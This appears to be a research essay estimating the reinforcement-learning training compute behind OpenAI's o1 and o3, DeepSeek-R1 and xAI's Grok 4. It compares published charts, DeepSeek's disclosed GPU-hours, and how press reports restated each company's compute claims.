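On the total-compute axis, the first three points would nearly overlap. Even once RL compute equaled pretraining compute, the whole curve would be less than a centimeter wide. To spread the points over four orders of magnitude, OpenAI would have needed to use about 10,000 times as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

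Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, argues against the other possibility, that the axis shows total compute. The earliest o1 point has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 but scores around 25 percent on AIME. If the axis showed total compute, that point would be a model that had barely begun pretraining, and AIME was hard even for the best models until late 2024. The fully pretrained GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent on the version of AIME that OpenAI used for o1. Josh You adds that OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from models whose pretraining was far from complete, for no clear reason.

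Suppose o3 used 1e26 FLOP in total, about as much as the largest training runs of the time. The first o1 point would then represent about 1e22 FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Josh You's argument is weaker if the early points were small, efficient models instead of checkpoints of a full-sized o1. But Epoch AI's figures imply that even Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, took at least 4e23 FLOP to pretrain, 40 times the compute of the hypothetical first point. Phi-4-reasoning also learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which the first version of o1 could not have done.

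Together with the words "this time in RL", this makes a strong case that the tenfold step refers to RL. It is still an inference, and Epoch AI presents it as one, writing that the axis "likely" shows reasoning training compute and that OpenAI's statement "almost certainly" refers to it. This qualification is easily lost when others repeat the claim. In its report on Epoch AI's analysis, the news site The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "says" it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, whereas OpenAI wrote "training compute". The Decoder explains a little later that the narrower meaning is Epoch AI's belief, but a reader who quotes only the first sentence would attribute Epoch AI's inference to OpenAI.

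### Which base model o3 used

The whole-run reading would be easier to defend if OpenAI had pretrained a much larger base model for o3 than for o1. But Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that its gains over 18 months came only from post-training and more RL compute. They cite no source for this, though SemiAnalysis may have heard it from people in the industry.

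AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* reaches a different answer. It relies on public information about the date a model's knowledge ends, which OpenAI sets in pretraining, and the price OpenAI charges developers, which tends to rise with model size. The forecasting group's best guess is that the December o3 came from GPT-4o and the April o3 from GPT-4.1, a cheaper base model. In the group's account, the December model needed too much test-time compute to sell, and when GPT-4.1's pretraining went well, OpenAI gave that model reasoning training and reused the o3 name.

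The two accounts may disagree less than they appear to. AI Futures Project says a developer can continue pretraining an old base model on newer data, and it counts the result as a new base. If OpenAI made GPT-4.1 that way, one analyst could call it the GPT-4o base and another could call it a different model. Neither account involves OpenAI pretraining a much larger base for the April o3.

In November 2026, OpenAI released relevant data when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as part of a proposal to use the measure in shared safety standards. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI had held out of training.

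The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token in the test text, given the tokens before it. A lower number means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate".

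*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Lorica discusses both OpenAI's post and the reply by Anthropic's Kaplan, but doesn't specify which one the comparison comes from or which index the scores use. Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern.

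Equal loss is good evidence against a much larger pretraining run for o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in OpenAI's data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and attributes the exception, GPT-4.5, to its larger size. AI Futures Project puts GPT-4.5 at about five times the size of GPT-4o. An increase that large evidently shows up in the loss, so a base model with ten times GPT-4o's pretraining should have stood out too.

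But equal loss is weak evidence that o1 and o3 share a base. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 per year until early 2026, so the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2 percent per year. OpenAI released GPT-4o about a year before o3. A new base model that kept to this trend would therefore also have had "roughly the same" loss. If o3 used GPT-4o's base, the two losses should be identical, but Lorica's wording could equally describe identical losses or a small gap.

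Two weaknesses of the data matter less here than for the long trend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so longer tokens can raise it even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, but the change came before both GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI also admits that the held-out text is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the trend is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A small test set still makes it harder to distinguish two base models that differ slightly.

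Equal loss also does not mean equal pretraining compute, because a developer with better data and methods can reach the same loss with less compute. Raschka says he would still like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. The loss data therefore do not establish that o1 and o3 used the same amount of pretraining compute, but nothing in them suggests that it grew tenfold.

Readers also cannot infer the amount of RL from the capability gain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined reasoning models whose parameters are public. At a fixed base-model perplexity, their score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as the overall frontier of such models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov attributes such gains mainly to post-training, which includes better problems and algorithms as well as more compute. o3 also had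 tools that o1 lacked. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are therefore consistent with a tenfold increase in RL compute over o1, but also with other explanations.

Which base model o3 used affects how to read "ten times" even if the claim covers RL alone. The compute per token grows with the number of parameters the model uses. Ten times the FLOP would be enough for 20 times as many RL tokens if o3's base used half as many parameters as o1's, but only five times as many tokens if it used twice as many parameters.

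### What counts as RL compute

Epoch AI concedes that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures training compute for reasoning models. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its figure includes generating the model's attempts at problems, grading those attempts, failed runs, or supervised fine-tuning on worked examples.

Many of these choices would not matter if OpenAI had trained o3 exactly as it trained o1, only for longer. Leaving out grading, for example, would lower both totals by the same proportion, and the ratio would still be ten. Omitting a component changes the ratio only if its share of the total compute differed between the two models.

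Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. Suppose that o1 and o3 are the same size, and that o1 learned from every token it generated, while for o3 OpenAI generated 16 times as many tokens and discarded half. Then o3 used 16 times o1's generation compute, 8 times its learning compute, and 10 times the total. OpenAI could then claim "8x", "10x" or "16x" for the same pair of runs, depending on what it counted.

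There is good reason to think the mix did change. OpenAI used RL to train o3 to use tools, including web search and Python, and describes it as among the first of its reasoning models that can combine all the tools in ChatGPT. Buntz reports that at the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman mentioned a hard task on which o3 made 600 tool calls in a row. During such a call, a CPU may be running a program while the GPUs sit idle. A count in GPU-hours could include that idle time, but a count in FLOP would not. Grading may also have taken more compute. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with very little compute, but for open-ended work a developer may need another large model to grade it.

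A model's reported training compute can depend on whether the developer includes the compute used to generate data for supervised fine-tuning. AI Futures Project describes a method in which a developer has its best model attempt a problem many times, perhaps 1,000, and trains a new model on a solution with the most common answer. If the models are the same size and the attempts equally long, generating the 1,000 attempts takes over 300 times as much arithmetic as training on the one the developer keeps. OpenAI could count the compute used for generation toward the new model, the old one, or data production in general. If it used o1 to write examples for o3, this choice could change o3's total considerably.

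Including compute from an earlier run would make a smaller difference. If OpenAI started o3's RL from a finished o1, as it did for its programming-olympiad model, the tenfold total could include the compute already used for o1. The new RL would then have used nine times as much compute as o1's. Failed runs could matter more, since longer runs have more chances to fail. If OpenAI had to restart o3's training from an earlier checkpoint several times, the total chip time would exceed the compute behind the final model, and the chart wouldn't show the difference.

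## From a ratio to an absolute figure: anchors for o1 and o3

If OpenAI's tenfold step refers to RL, then o3's RL compute is ten times o1's. That is one equation with two unknowns, and OpenAI has published neither. To get a figure in FLOP, an analyst needs an anchor, a model whose RL compute outsiders know or can estimate, and some reason to think that it resembles o1. The estimate is then a product of three factors:

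o3's RL compute = anchor's RL compute × (o1's RL compute ÷ anchor's RL compute) × 10

OpenAI supplied only the factor of 10, and others don't always repeat it exactly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* cites OpenAI for an increase of more than tenfold. The anchor's developer may publish enough to calculate the first factor. The middle factor is the weakest because analysts have to justify it without any data from OpenAI.

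In May 2025, Epoch AI considered four possible anchors: DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, and a remark about costs by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### The first estimate for DeepSeek-R1

R1 was the main anchor. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with a paper that described the RL method but not the compute. Ege Erdil worked out a figure in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* by counting the tokens the model must have generated:

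8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6e23 FLOP

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. The last factor is the number of FLOP per active parameter per token. Erdil assumed 4 FLOP for generating a token, rather than the usual 2, because of R1's unusual attention mechanism, and another 4 for learning from it.

He read the number of steps and the average length off figures in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so he took both from DeepSeek's earlier work. He called this the biggest source of uncertainty and noted that 512 questions per step was also plausible, which would halve the result.

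Erdil estimated that the RL run used about 2 trillion tokens and 6e23 FLOP, and cost about $1 million. Its compute was about 20 percent of the roughly 3e24 FLOP used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3. These figures cover only the run that produced R1-Zero, the experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. Erdil considered doubling the cost to allow for R1's own RL, but kept $1 million because he thought that figure was as likely to be too high as too low.

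### Equal scores, unequal compute

Epoch AI treated R1 as comparable to o1 because the two models had similar scores. o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported results for both models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with the 74.4 percent that OpenAI reported for o1.

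The Phi-4 reasoning models show how little a benchmark score reveals about RL compute. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe how they made Phi-4-reasoning without any RL, by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 1.4 million prompts and answers, with reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. They then gave a copy a short RL run to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Both models perform about as well as R1 on AIME 2025.

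Epoch AI estimates that the RL for the "plus" version used about 4e19 FLOP, 1/15,000 of its figure for R1. The fine-tuning used 16 billion tokens, or about 1.3e21 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which is more than 30 times the RL compute. The model got most of its reasoning ability by imitating a model already trained with RL, and Microsoft's total does not include the compute for that earlier RL.

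Llama-Nemotron Ultra has the same problem in a milder form. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that Nvidia first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by R1, which brought it close to R1's performance. Nvidia then ran RL until the scores on reasoning tasks stopped improving. This was the run of 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly ten days on 576 chips. Epoch AI converts this to about 1e23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, from which Nvidia had derived the model. But those 140,000 hours covered only the last step, from nearly R1's level to slightly above it. OpenAI had to get o1 to that level without another company's finished reasoning model to copy.

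In an extreme case, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own RL-trained models. Without any RL of its own, the Llama model scored 70 percent on AIME 2024 in Nvidia's comparison tables, about four points below o1.

These anchors come from models that learned to reason partly from another model's outputs, so they are too low for a model trained without such outputs. Epoch AI warns that they may not be informative about o1 or o3 for this reason. R1-Zero is a much better match because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

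Even two models trained from scratch can get similar scores with different amounts of compute. Abdin and colleagues found that AIME results can differ by 5 to 10 points when a tester repeats the same evaluation, even when each result is an average of five runs. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, each tenfold increase in RL compute added 16.5 points, so a difference of 5 to 10 points corresponds to a factor of 2 to 4 in compute, even if R1 and o1 had learned at the same rate.

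Josh You of Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably larger than DeepSeek's R1 because it costs much more to run. If o1 used 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same number of RL tokens as R1 would take 2.7 times as much compute. The evidence that o1 is larger is thin, though. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens and DeepSeek charged $2.20, but Epoch AI's earlier article attributes most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

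Either DeepSeek or OpenAI could have trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had less compute, so it had more reason to economize. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have known the method better.

### Amodei's dollar figures

The fourth anchor is a passage in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, about a week after R1's release. He wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He added that companies were now working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. R1 and o1 appeared to him to be at a similar scale.

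Epoch AI converted dollars into FLOP with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which took about 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. This gives 5e17 FLOP per dollar:

- $0.1 million buys 5e22 FLOP.
- $1 million buys 5e23 FLOP.
- $200 million buys 1e26 FLOP.

The price behind the conversion is sound. DeepSeek's figures for V3, quoted by Willison, are 2,788,000 H800-hours and $5,576,000, or $2 per GPU-hour. (The H800 is the version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.) The utilization is more doubtful because it comes from pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour and the 5 to 20 percent utilization that Denain and Wu assume for RL, $1 million buys only 9e22 to 3.6e23 FLOP.

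The dollar figures may also be hypothetical. Josh You could not tell whether Amodei had particular models in mind. Amodei knew what Anthropic had spent, but he was guessing about OpenAI and DeepSeek, and he acknowledged that outsiders cannot determine everything about DeepSeek's models. His remark is decent evidence that nobody had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an RL run, but weak evidence that o1 cost $1 million. He gives no basis beyond benchmark scores for comparing o1 with R1, so the comparison adds little to those scores.

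### From R1 to o3, with an error band

Suppose that o1's RL used somewhere between a tenth of R1's compute and ten times as much. That range is a judgment, but the uncertainties about size, efficiency and scores could easily add up to a factor of ten. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. R1's RL used 6e23 FLOP.
2. o1's RL used between 6e22 and 6e24 FLOP.
3. o3's RL used ten times as much as o1's, so between 6e23 and 6e25 FLOP.

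The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. At the bottom of the range, o3's RL used no more compute than R1's, and at the top it used more than the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI did not publish a range like this, and wrote that it was "unclear if these shed much light on o1 or o3's training compute". It concluded that RL for o1, and most likely for o3, used less compute than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 1e26 FLOP. It thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, because R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had apparently used more than 1e23 FLOP for RL, and o1 and o3 could have used more.

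Press coverage stated the estimate more firmly. The Decoder reported that "Today's reasoning phases typically fall between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP", a range that Epoch AI's article doesn't contain. The same report puts Phi-4-reasoning below 1e20 FLOP.

### DeepSeek's own GPU-hours

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, and DeepSeek disclosed what the training had cost. Guo and colleagues leave the figures to the supplementary material, which also appears in the revised version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

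| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hours match DeepSeek's description of the runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU-hours.

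The total excludes V3's pretraining, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly describes the $294,000 as additional to the about $6 million spent on the base model. The total also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips. The line for R1 covers two rounds of RL, each preceded by fine-tuning, and DeepSeek does not break down the hours by stage.

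Some reports mixed up the stages. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* pairs the $294,000 with 80 hours on 512 chips, but those 80 hours account for only $82,000 of it.

An H800 can perform at most 9.89e14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Denain and Wu. The conversion from GPU-hours is therefore:

147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89e14 FLOP per second × utilization = 5.2e23 FLOP × utilization

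This comes to 2.6e22 FLOP at 5 percent utilization and 1.0e23 FLOP at 20 percent. By this measure, Epoch AI's figure of 6e23 FLOP is 6 to 23 times too high.

A stricter comparison uses only R1-Zero, the run that Erdil was estimating. At full utilization, its 101,000 GPU-hours would allow 3.6e23 FLOP, so 6e23 would have required the chips to run at about 170 percent of their 16-bit peak. Even if DeepSeek had done all the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed, utilization would have had to exceed 80 percent, compared with about 23 percent in V3's pretraining.

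The error came mostly from the number that Erdil had flagged. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each training step used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions, whereas Erdil had assumed 65,536. Over 10,400 steps (he had assumed 8,000), R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of what he had assumed. DeepSeek capped the length of an answer at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and at 65,536 for the rest. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of the estimated 2 trillion.

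These counts also suggest that utilization was low. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Erdil assumed, his formula gives about 6e21 FLOP, so the chips ran at less than 2 percent of their peak. An average of 10,000 tokens would give about 1.6e22 FLOP and 4 percent utilization. Both utilization rates are below the main range that Denain and Wu use for RL but within the 1 to 10 percent range in their appendix. The true compute figure for R1-Zero may therefore be 30 to 100 times lower than the figure analysts used as an anchor.

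Erdil's cost estimate was more accurate, at $1 million against an actual $294,000. He assumed far too many tokens, but he also assumed, too optimistically, that the chips would process them about as efficiently as in pretraining, and the two errors partly canceled. The actual cost lies between Amodei's figures of $0.1 million and $1 million, so his sense of the scale seems good, at least for R1.

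The disclosure also explains why published figures for R1-Zero's RL as a share of pretraining differ so much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives 3.75 percent, which matches 100,000 GPU-hours of RL divided by the 2.66 million GPU-hours of V3's pretraining, so it is a share of chip time. Epoch AI's 20 percent was a share of FLOP. At 5 to 20 percent utilization, R1-Zero's share of FLOP is only about 0.5 to 2 percent.

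### How far o1 and o3 move

The table repeats the calculation for o3 with the new figures, under the same assumption that o1 was within a factor of ten of R1. The last three rows use 5 to 20 percent utilization.

| What counts as R1's RL | R1 (FLOP) | o1 (FLOP) | o3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 6e23 | 6e22 to 6e24 | 6e23 to 6e25 |
| All 147,000 GPU-hours | 2.6e22 to 1.0e23 | 2.6e21 to 1.0e24 | 2.6e22 to 1.0e25 |
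| R1-Zero only | 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 | 1.8e21 to 7.2e23 | 1.8e22 to 7.2e24 |
| The R1 stage only | 7.3e21 to 2.9e22 | 7.3e20 to 2.9e23 | 7.3e21 to 2.9e24 |

With all the GPU-hours included, the middle of the range for o3 falls more than tenfold, from 6e24 to about 5e23 FLOP. The range also widens because it now includes uncertainty about utilization, which the original single figure left out.

Each of the last three rows is defensible. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, and used R1-Zero to help write the fine-tuning examples, so R1-Zero's compute affected R1 only through data. A strict count of the RL that shaped R1's parameters would include at most the 41,000 hours in the last row, while a count of what it took to produce R1 would include all 147,000.

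A reader can estimate cost directly from GPU-hours, without calculating FLOP. If OpenAI measured its tenfold increase in GPU-hours and o1 used as many as R1, o3 would have used about 1.5 million GPU-hours, costing $3 million at the price DeepSeek assumed. A factor of ten either way gives a range of $0.3 million to $30 million. This calculation needs no assumption about utilization, but it assumes that OpenAI's chips were about as fast as DeepSeek's.

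The new figures make it look even more likely that o3's RL was smaller than the largest training runs, as Epoch AI concluded, since the top of the revised range is a tenth of 1e26 FLOP. But they remove most of the support for Epoch AI's qualification, "not by many orders of magnitude." R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra reach 1e23 FLOP only at 20 percent utilization.

But DeepSeek's disclosure changes the estimate for o1 only if OpenAI used about as much compute for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1, and a lower figure for R1 makes that harder to assume. If the amounts differed, OpenAI more likely used more, because it had more chips and was developing the method first. Ord's rough figures, 1 percent of a pretraining run of about 1e25 FLOP, would give 1e23 FLOP for o1 and ten times that, 1e24, for o3. Both are above the middle of the revised ranges but well within them.

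Later work has barely narrowed the range. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, written almost a year after o1's launch, attributes the model's gains to a major algorithmic innovation rather than "a lot more training compute". That fits a small RL stage but doesn't distinguish 1e22 FLOP from 1e24.

OpenAI's budget is no more help in estimating o1's RL compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The RL for o1 must have cost less than that, but the GPU-hour method puts it at no more than about $3 million, and even a hundred times that amount would fit within the budget.

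## The Grok 4 chart: what "pretraining scale" is compared with

OpenAI's charts compare the RL compute of o1 and o3 only with earlier RL compute. In July 2025, xAI published a Grok 4 chart comparing RL compute with pretraining compute, the comparison forecasters lack for OpenAI's models.

About two and a half minutes into the Grok 4 livestream, xAI showed a bar chart of successive Grok models, with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange. The white part of Grok 4's bar is as tall as Grok 3's, and the orange part is about as tall as the white.

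The vertical axis has no labels, as Lambert (2025) points out in *xAI's Grok 4*. Stacked bars usually have a linear axis that starts at zero. If these do, their heights are proportional to compute, and Grok 4's RL used about as much compute as its pretraining. But the slide gives no unit, so the two stages could be equal in chip time or in number of arithmetic operations, and outsiders can't tell whether the designer drew the bars to scale.

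Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, advises against treating the plot as precise. He also warns against concluding from it that RL is already reaching its limits. He thinks the benchmark results and the speed of new releases suggest otherwise.

### What xAI wrote and what its staff said

Under the heading "Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning" on its launch page, xAI says it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It says new infrastructure and algorithms raised the compute efficiency of its training sixfold, and that the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

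"At pretraining scale" could refer to the total compute or to the number of chips working at once. Suppose pretraining used 100,000 chips for 90 days and RL used 200,000 chips for nine days. The RL run would have used twice as many chips but a fifth of the chip time. The first meaning fits the slide better, since the bars represent amounts of compute.

In the last claim, "previously" could refer to xAI's own RL, anyone's RL, or any training run. The most likely baseline is Grok 3 Reasoning, the version of Grok 3 that xAI trained with RL, because the page discusses that model just before this claim and explains that its results suggested RL could scale much further.

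*xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) identifies the three people who spoke about compute in the livestream. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so that Grok 4's training was 100 times Grok 2's. According to the machine transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), the research scientist Tony Wu then said that there are "two types of training compute". He said the increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining, while for Grok 4 xAI put a lot of compute into reasoning and RL.

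Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, spoke next. He presented Grok 4 as showing what happens when xAI puts all 200,000 GPUs into RL, with ten times more compute than "any of the models out there."

### One factor of ten, several baselines

xAI's launch produced at least five comparisons, and only some of them came with a clear baseline.

| Claim | What is being compared | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "At pretraining scale" | Grok 4's RL | A pretraining run, probably Grok 3's |
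| "Over an order of magnitude more compute" | Grok 4's RL | Unnamed, probably the RL of Grok 3 Reasoning |
| Sixfold compute efficiency | Training methods | Unnamed, probably xAI's earlier methods |
| Musk's factor of 100 | "Training" | Grok 2 |
| Ba's factor of ten | Grok 4's RL | The RL of any other model |

Journalists and analysts made different claims about the chart. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Lambert reads the slide the same way, with Grok 3 Reasoning as the baseline. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also treats the step as an increase in RL and describes it as similar to the one from o1 to o3.

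TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) instead led with equal spending on pretraining and RL, which it called an industry first. This is compatible with The Information's reading, which compares Grok 4's RL with Grok 3's RL rather than with Grok 4's own pretraining. The claim of an industry first is harder to support because other leading developers had not published the figures needed to check it.

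*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* makes the much larger claim that training the new model took over ten times as much processing power as training the previous version. This claim seems to come from reading xAI's sentence about "over an order of magnitude more compute" without the heading that limits it to RL.

Buntz's report also changes a baseline. Ba compared Grok 4 with any model "out there", which would include xAI's own Grok 3 Reasoning, but Buntz paraphrases this as "any rival model". If Ba had Grok 3 Reasoning in mind as the closest competitor, his factor of ten may be the same one that appears on the launch page.

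Descriptions of the earlier step, from Grok 2 to Grok 3, vary similarly. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its researchers said they had trained the model with 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The trade magazine R&D World instead says that Colossus is 10 to 15 times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, also attributes an order-of-magnitude increase to the cluster's power, but compares it with "previous state-of-the-art models".

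Training compute depends on how long a cluster runs as well as how powerful it is. If xAI had trained Grok 3 on a cluster ten times as powerful as Grok 2's, but for half as long, Grok 3 would have used only five times Grok 2's compute.

### Twenty times Grok 2, or a hundred

We can check whether the claims are consistent by setting Grok 2's training compute at 1. Ba said at the launch that xAI had scaled pretraining tenfold for Grok 3, so Grok 3's pretraining is 10. The slide shows Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining and an equal amount of RL.

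| Model | Pretraining | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| Grok 3 Reasoning, with a tenth of Grok 4's RL | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Grok 4, as on the slide | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grok 4, with Musk's total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

By the slide's proportions, Grok 4 used 20 times Grok 2's training compute. To reach 100 times with the same pretraining, RL would need 90 times Grok 2's compute. That is nine times as much as pretraining, so the orange (RL) part of the bar would be nine times as tall as the white (pretraining) part.

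The upper end of xAI's range for Grok 3 narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If Grok 3's pretraining was 15 units, the slide implies a total of 30. A total of 100 would require 85 units of RL, between five and six times the pretraining.

The slide and the launch page are consistent. If Grok 4's RL equaled its pretraining and was over ten times the RL of Grok 3 Reasoning, then the earlier model's RL was just under a tenth of its pretraining. That is more than the 3.75 percent of pretraining chip time that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but not by a surprising amount for a company with far more chips.

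Total compute grew much less than the phrase "ten times" suggests, from 11 for Grok 3 Reasoning to 20 for Grok 4, a factor of 1.8. If all of Grok 4's training had taken ten times the compute used for Grok 3 Reasoning, the total would have been 110, with 100 of it in RL.

### Ways to reconcile the numbers

The simplest explanation is that Musk was speaking loosely. He multiplied two factors of ten, but the first applied to pretraining and the second to RL. Multiplying ratios works only if each one starts from the quantity the last one ended with. If a company's rent rises tenfold one year and its electricity bill rises tenfold the next, its costs haven't risen a hundredfold. Immediately afterward, Wu effectively corrected Musk with a remark about two types of compute.

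Musk's number may instead measure effective compute, which is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. Physical compute is the arithmetic that the chips perform. If a developer makes its method six times as efficient, each unit of physical compute counts as six units of effective compute.

xAI's sixfold gain could bring the total close to 100. Ten physical units of RL would count as 60, and adding 10 for pretraining gives 70. If Grok 3's pretraining was 15, the total would be 15 + 90, or 105. The exact match is at 14.3, which is inside the range of 10 to 15 that xAI gave in February. But this is probably a coincidence, since Musk explained his figure as two steps of an order of magnitude each and didn't mention efficiency.

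xAI credits the sixfold gain to infrastructure as well as algorithms, so it is also unclear how much of the gain belongs in effective compute. If better infrastructure raised utilization, multiplying a FLOP total by six would count part of the gain twice.

The distinction matters more if the slide shows effective compute. Ten effective units of RL would take only about 1.7 physical units, so RL would be a sixth of pretraining instead of equal to it, and Grok 4's physical total would be 11.7. If the launch page also counted effective compute, the "order of magnitude" over Grok 3 Reasoning could be less than a doubling of physical compute. xAI's wording makes this unlikely, though, because the company wrote of "training on" that much compute and listed the efficiency gain among the innovations that made the run possible.

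A broader count of effective compute credits RL with the pretraining it replaces. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training achieve what previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

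By that measure, Grok 3's 10 units of pretraining would be equivalent to about 100 after reasoning training, which matches Musk's number. But at least most of that gain would also apply to Grok 3 Reasoning, so it wouldn't explain a further tenfold step to Grok 4. Epoch AI also describes its factor as a rough estimate, based on limited data, and says it varies with the benchmark.

A logarithmic axis could in principle also reconcile the slide with Musk's total. If the axis started at Grok 2's compute, a white part ending at 10 times that amount and an orange part continuing to 100 times would be equally tall. But Grok 2's own bar would then have no height, and RL would use nine times as much compute as pretraining, which would be an odd use of "pretraining scale".

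Finally, Grok 4 might have had a larger pretraining run than Grok 3. For two equal stages to total 100, each would have to be 50, which is five times Grok 3's pretraining compute. Musk said in the livestream that Grok 4 was based on version six of xAI's foundation model, but he didn't explain whether that version came from a new pretraining run. A fivefold increase would contradict the slide, which shows the same amount of pretraining for both models, and Wu's account, in which the pretraining step came between Grok 2 and Grok 3.

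The explanation that Musk was speaking loosely needs the fewest extra assumptions and is consistent with both the slide and the written page. If a reader has to choose, 20 to 30 times Grok 2 is the better figure for the total, and 100 is best read as two separate increases that Musk multiplied together.

### How xAI could know its rivals' RL compute

Ba's comparison with "any of the models out there" has a different weakness, because it depends on every competitor's RL compute as well as xAI's own. xAI knows how much compute it used for Grok 4, but OpenAI had published only a ratio for o3, and estimates of the absolute amount came from outside OpenAI.

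Those estimates are inconclusive. The range for o3 based on Epoch AI's original figure for R1 reaches 6e25 FLOP, so if Grok 4's RL used about 1e26 FLOP, its lead over o3 could have been less than twofold. DeepSeek's disclosure lowers the top of the range to 1e25 FLOP, which would make a tenfold lead plausible, but DeepSeek published those figures two months after Ba spoke.

xAI may have had better information. Researchers move between companies, and people in the industry hear things that they don't publish. Ba gave no source, however, and what he did mention was the size of Colossus. A developer can make a reasonable guess about who has the largest cluster, but a competitor with fewer chips could have trained for longer or given RL a larger share of them.

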